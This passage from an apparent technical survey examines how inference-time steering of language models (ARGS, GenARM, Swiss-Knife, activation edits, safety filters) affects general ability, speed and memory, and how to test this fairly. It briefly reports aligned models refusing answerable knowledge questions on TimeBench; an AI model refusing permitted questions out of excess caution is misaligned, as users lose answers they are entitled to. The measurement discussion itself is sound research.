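| Llama 3.1 70B | Small model starts the answer | Helpful, harmless and honest | GSM8K | 82.34 | 82.49 | +0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Small model starts the answer | Helpful, harmless and honest | HumanEval | 51.83 | 53.05 | +1.22 |
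| Gemma 2 27B | Small model starts the answer | Helpful, harmless and honest | GSM8K | 82.56 | 85.52 | +2.96 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Small model starts the answer | Helpful, harmless and honest | HumanEval | 62.80 | 65.85 | +3.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, supervised fine-tuning only | TSAN | General preference | MATH-500 | 22.0 | 28.2 | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss 20B | TSAN | General preference | MATH-500 | 96.0 | 97.6 | +1.6 |
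| gpt-oss 20B | TPO | General preference | MATH-500 | 96.0 | 95.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen 7B | Stepwise selection | Engagement | MATH | 68.5 | 70.1 | +1.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | Best of 8,192, smallest reward model | General preference | GSM8K | – | – | −5.6% (relative) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Activations reflected across a boundary | Honesty | MMLU | – | 78.9 | about −3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Activations moved to a fixed target | Honesty | MMLU | – | – | −16 |
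| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 14 styles, one at a time | 171 MMLU questions | 64.1 | 46.3 | −17.8 |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 14 styles, one at a time | 171 MMLU questions | 85.5 | 73.4 | −12.1 |

General ability can survive steering, but freezing the weights doesn't guarantee it. Editing activations causes the largest losses and has side effects on other behaviours. Song and colleagues' method, in which the frozen model generates most of a mathematics solution, caused no measurable loss. Proxy-tuning falls in between. Liu and colleagues found that its answers were more truthful than a directly tuned model's on open-ended questions but less accurate on multiple-choice ones. None of the results in the table comes from a run that balanced separately weighted objectives, so the effect of that balancing on general ability remains largely untested.

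### Steering only where it is needed

If steering damages general ability, steering less often should reduce the damage. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers a frozen model only when it is uncertain about the next token, meaning that the entropy, −Σ p(v) log p(v), reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 nats. If the model gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.8 and "drowsiness" 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats, so the method leaves this medical fact alone. If three ways of opening the answer are equally likely, the entropy is 1.10 nats, so the method steers the opening. Steering could still alter facts that the model is uncertain about, because the entropy can exceed the threshold there too.

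Hu and colleagues report that steering 20% to 80% of tokens gave the best balance between reward and computation. The quality of the guidance also matters. When ARGS steered every token of a small Qwen model, it raised the average harmlessness reward from −6.47 to −3.51 but lowered the reward on ordinary requests from 1.81 to −9.57. Hu and colleagues' own value model, trained so that its average prediction over an answer matched the answer's reward, also steered every token and raised the two rewards to 16.25 and 5.53. A separate reward model graded all these answers, which reduces the risk of over-optimisation but doesn't test knowledge.

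Einbinder and colleagues use a filter instead. A value function estimates V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if a given token comes next. The decoder removes every token with V below a threshold c and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If "bleeding" and "drowsiness" both pass, their probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2, whereas GenARM could change them.

The filter also comes with a guarantee. If the frozen model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of its safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

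c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

The proof uses the fact that V is a martingale under the frozen model, meaning that its expected next value equals its current one. Among answers that end up safe, the ratio (1 − V)/V is also a martingale. It starts at (1 − p)/p, and a standard inequality limits how often it can rise to (1 − c)/c, the level at which the filter acts.

With c = 0.3, the bound is 4.8% for a prompt the model answers safely 90% of the time. For a mathematics problem it answers safely 99.9% of the time, the bound is 0.04%, so the filter would barely affect mathematics. These bounds hold only if V is exact. A learned classifier may wrongly reject tokens in chemistry or French, so developers need to set the threshold using safe answers held out from training. That check covers only the kinds of prompt it includes. The method also handles only a single yes-or-no objective, not a weighted balance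 between several.

Entesari and colleagues instead limit the size of each change. They penalise a steering vector by half the variance of the changes it makes to the logits, weighted by the model's own probabilities. For small changes, this is close to the KL divergence. In the three-token example at the start, raising the logit of "usually" by 1 gives a penalty of 0.10, compared with a KL divergence of 0.12 nats. The approximation gets worse as steering gets stronger, which is when protecting general ability matters most. Their method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven settings, with diversity and coherence similar to best-of-N. The programming test steered the model towards good programs, so it doesn't show whether programming ability survives steering towards something else.

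### What a fair test needs

A fair test would fine-tune one copy of an instruction-tuned model and steer another toward the same objectives. Both copies should reach the same score on each objective, according to a grader that neither method used. Otherwise a barely steered model will seem to preserve ability well. Shen and colleagues ran ARGS with a reward coefficient of 1.5 in one experiment but lowered it to 0.4 in another to avoid incoherent text. A benchmark score for ARGS is therefore hard to interpret without the coefficient and the alignment scores achieved with it.

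All versions should also get the same amount of computation. If the steered model writes seven candidates for each problem, the others should be allowed to write seven answers and return the most common one. Gains from extra reasoning can easily be mistaken for an effect of steering. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares 15 methods, and the largest gains came from prompts that made the model deliberate. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score by 12.0 points on 200 TruthfulQA questions and by 5.6 on TriviaQA.

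Tests of general ability should count refusals separately from wrong answers. *TimeBench* (2023), a benchmark of reasoning about time, reports drops of up to 22% after alignment, partly because the aligned models declined to answer questions that required knowledge. Suppose the unsteered model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, while the steered model refuses 20 and gets 64 of the other 80 right. Its overall accuracy has fallen from 80% to 64%, but it is still right 80% of the time when it answers. Wrong answers and refusals both fail the user, but the developer needs to know whether to look for missing knowledge or excessive caution. Accuracy on attempted questions can overstate the ability of a model that refuses the hardest ones, so a test should report both accuracy figures and the refusal rate.

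The ability tests should differ from the alignment data. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) uses separate datasets to define the steering objective and to measure general ability. For the medical chatbot, a good set of tests would include drug interactions, dose calculations, programming and questions in other languages. The tester should also steer the same tokens as in real use. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, the main side-effect tests steer only the last token of the prompt, and the paper's method did about as well on MMLU as the earlier method it was compared with. With the earlier method, the model's output collapsed into web addresses only when the tests steered every token.

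Finally, the tester should decide in advance how large a drop still counts as "no loss", and use an equivalence test like Yuan's. This takes more questions than many benchmarks contain. Suppose this margin is 2 points, and one answer in ten changes between right and wrong when steering is on. With HumanEval's 164 problems, the 90% confidence interval would extend about 4 points in each direction, so the test couldn't establish equivalence even if the scores with and without steering were identical.

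### When the question format hides the ability

A badly chosen format can make all these precautions useless. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured the general knowledge of Gemma4-E2B, a small chat model, before and after further training on plain text about facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for. On MMLU, where guessing would score 0.25, the model scored 0.290 before this training and 0.528 after. Such text is unlikely to have taught the model that much general knowledge, so the format probably made the first score too low.

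The original chat model scored low because of the test's format. The test presented each question as plain text, without the markers that show a chat model where the user's turn and its own turn begin, and compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of letting the model write a reply. Training on plain text made the model better at continuing plain text, so its score then reflected knowledge it already had. Two separate software packages gave almost the same low score, so a programming error was unlikely. Yamamoto and Kawahara left the original chat model out of their comparison because of this format problem.

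The same format could make a harmful steering method look safe. If the unsteered model scores 0.29, steering that destroyed all its knowledge would lower the score by only about 0.04. Tests based on option probabilities also can't evaluate best-of-N, which only chooses among finished answers. The tester should therefore use the normal chat format, let the model write its answers, and first check that the unsteered model gets a plausible score.

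### Speed and memory

Steering also makes every answer slower to generate. *Swiss-Knife* reports speeds for several methods, and the last column shows how long each would take to generate a 200-token answer.

| Method | Tokens per second | Seconds for 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered 7B model | 24.5 | 8 |
| MOD | 8.08 | 25 |
| Swiss-Knife, one scorer | 4.83 | 41 |
| ARGS | 4.05 | 49 |
| Swiss-Knife, three scorers | 2.13 | 94 |

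With three scorers, Swiss-Knife is 11.5 times slower than the unsteered model. Going from one scorer to three adds 0.26 seconds per token, or about 0.13 seconds per scorer. If each further scorer added the same delay, ten objectives would reduce the speed to about 0.7 tokens per second, and a 200-token answer would take more than four and a half minutes. MOD takes three times as long as the unsteered model, as expected from running three models in turn.

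GenARM is much faster than most methods that use reward models. With a frozen 7B model and one 7B reward model on a single graphics card, it generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds. ARGS was about as fast on the same task, but CARDS took 87 seconds and Transfer-Q took even longer. These times aren't comparable with those in the table because the hardware and software may differ. They also cover only one objective. Adding reward models for more objectives would slow GenARM down, a slowdown that PARM and UniARM avoid.

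At two bytes per parameter, a 7B model takes 14 GB of memory, so mixing three fully fine-tuned ones takes 42 GB. LoRA add-ons to one shared model need far less, and the three that Xie and colleagues trained for GenARM add about 38 MB in total. Sharing weights saves little time, though, because the model still has to run separately with each add-on. Guiding a 65B model with a separate 7B reward model raises the memory for weights from 130 to 144 GB, while running DeRa with two 70B models takes 280 GB. Each model also needs memory for its record of the conversation so far.

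Hu and colleagues reduced the computation needed by combining sparse steering with best-of-N, which took three to six times fewer model runs to reach the same quality. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a small model to propose text for a larger one, which cuts the total time by up to 28%. With the same reduction, Swiss-Knife would still be about eight times slower than the unsteered model.

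Whether steering takes less computation than fine-tuning depends on how many requests the model will answer. Mo and colleagues calculate that TSAN needs 11.78 quadrillion arithmetic operations per request, 0.016% of the 72,840 quadrillion needed to train their 70B model with DPO. After about 6,200 requests, TSAN has used as much computation as the training. A small clinic might take years to receive that many questions, while a popular chatbot could receive them within minutes. Steering compares better when preference weights change often. If the developer would otherwise train twenty models, the break-even point rises to about 124,000 requests. Swiss-Knife can swap one scorer for another in 0.05 milliseconds.

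### Training the steered behaviour back into the weights

Once a developer has found a good setting, they can avoid the extra computation of steering by training the original model to behave like the steered one. They can have the steered model answer a large set of prompts, discard the bad answers, and fine-tune the original model on the rest. Alternatively, they can use distillation, with the steered model as the teacher. The trained model then runs at normal speed and needs no reward models. When Son and colleagues trained a model on RMOD's answers, it kept most of RMOD's advantage.

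The steered answers can also come from smaller models. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses contrastive decoding, which amplifies the difference between two models' predictions, to get training answers from models with 3 billion parameters. Training on these answers substantially improved the alignment scores of Qwen and Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

This brings back the risk of forgetting, and it can also make the steering's mistakes permanent. If a reward model penalized the name of a drug, the fine-tuned model may learn to avoid that name, and removing the reward model will no longer bring it back. Answers from the steered model are probably safer training data than answers from a smaller model, because they stay closer to what the original model would write. The developer should still generate new answers as training goes on, because Chen and colleagues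 found that answers written in advance protect much less against forgetting.

Yamamoto and Kawahara show how much the loss of general ability can vary between kinds of training. They first trained an instruction-tuned 8B Llama model on synthetic text about a set of stories, then used their version of DPO to help it recall what it had learned. The average score on six general benchmarks fell by 6.3 points in the first stage and by only 0.8 in the second. School mathematics fell from 75.6 to 53.1 and then to 51.1. Half of the data in the second stage was general preference data, which probably limited the loss. They conclude that the loss depends on how much training changes the model, not on how much data it sees, but part of their evidence is a single run that hardly changed the model and lost only 0.2 points.

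A developer can use different approaches for different users. The clinic could train its most common setting into a LoRA add-on, keep the original weights, and steer only for unusual requests. The add-on would still need the same ability tests as any other fine-tuned model.
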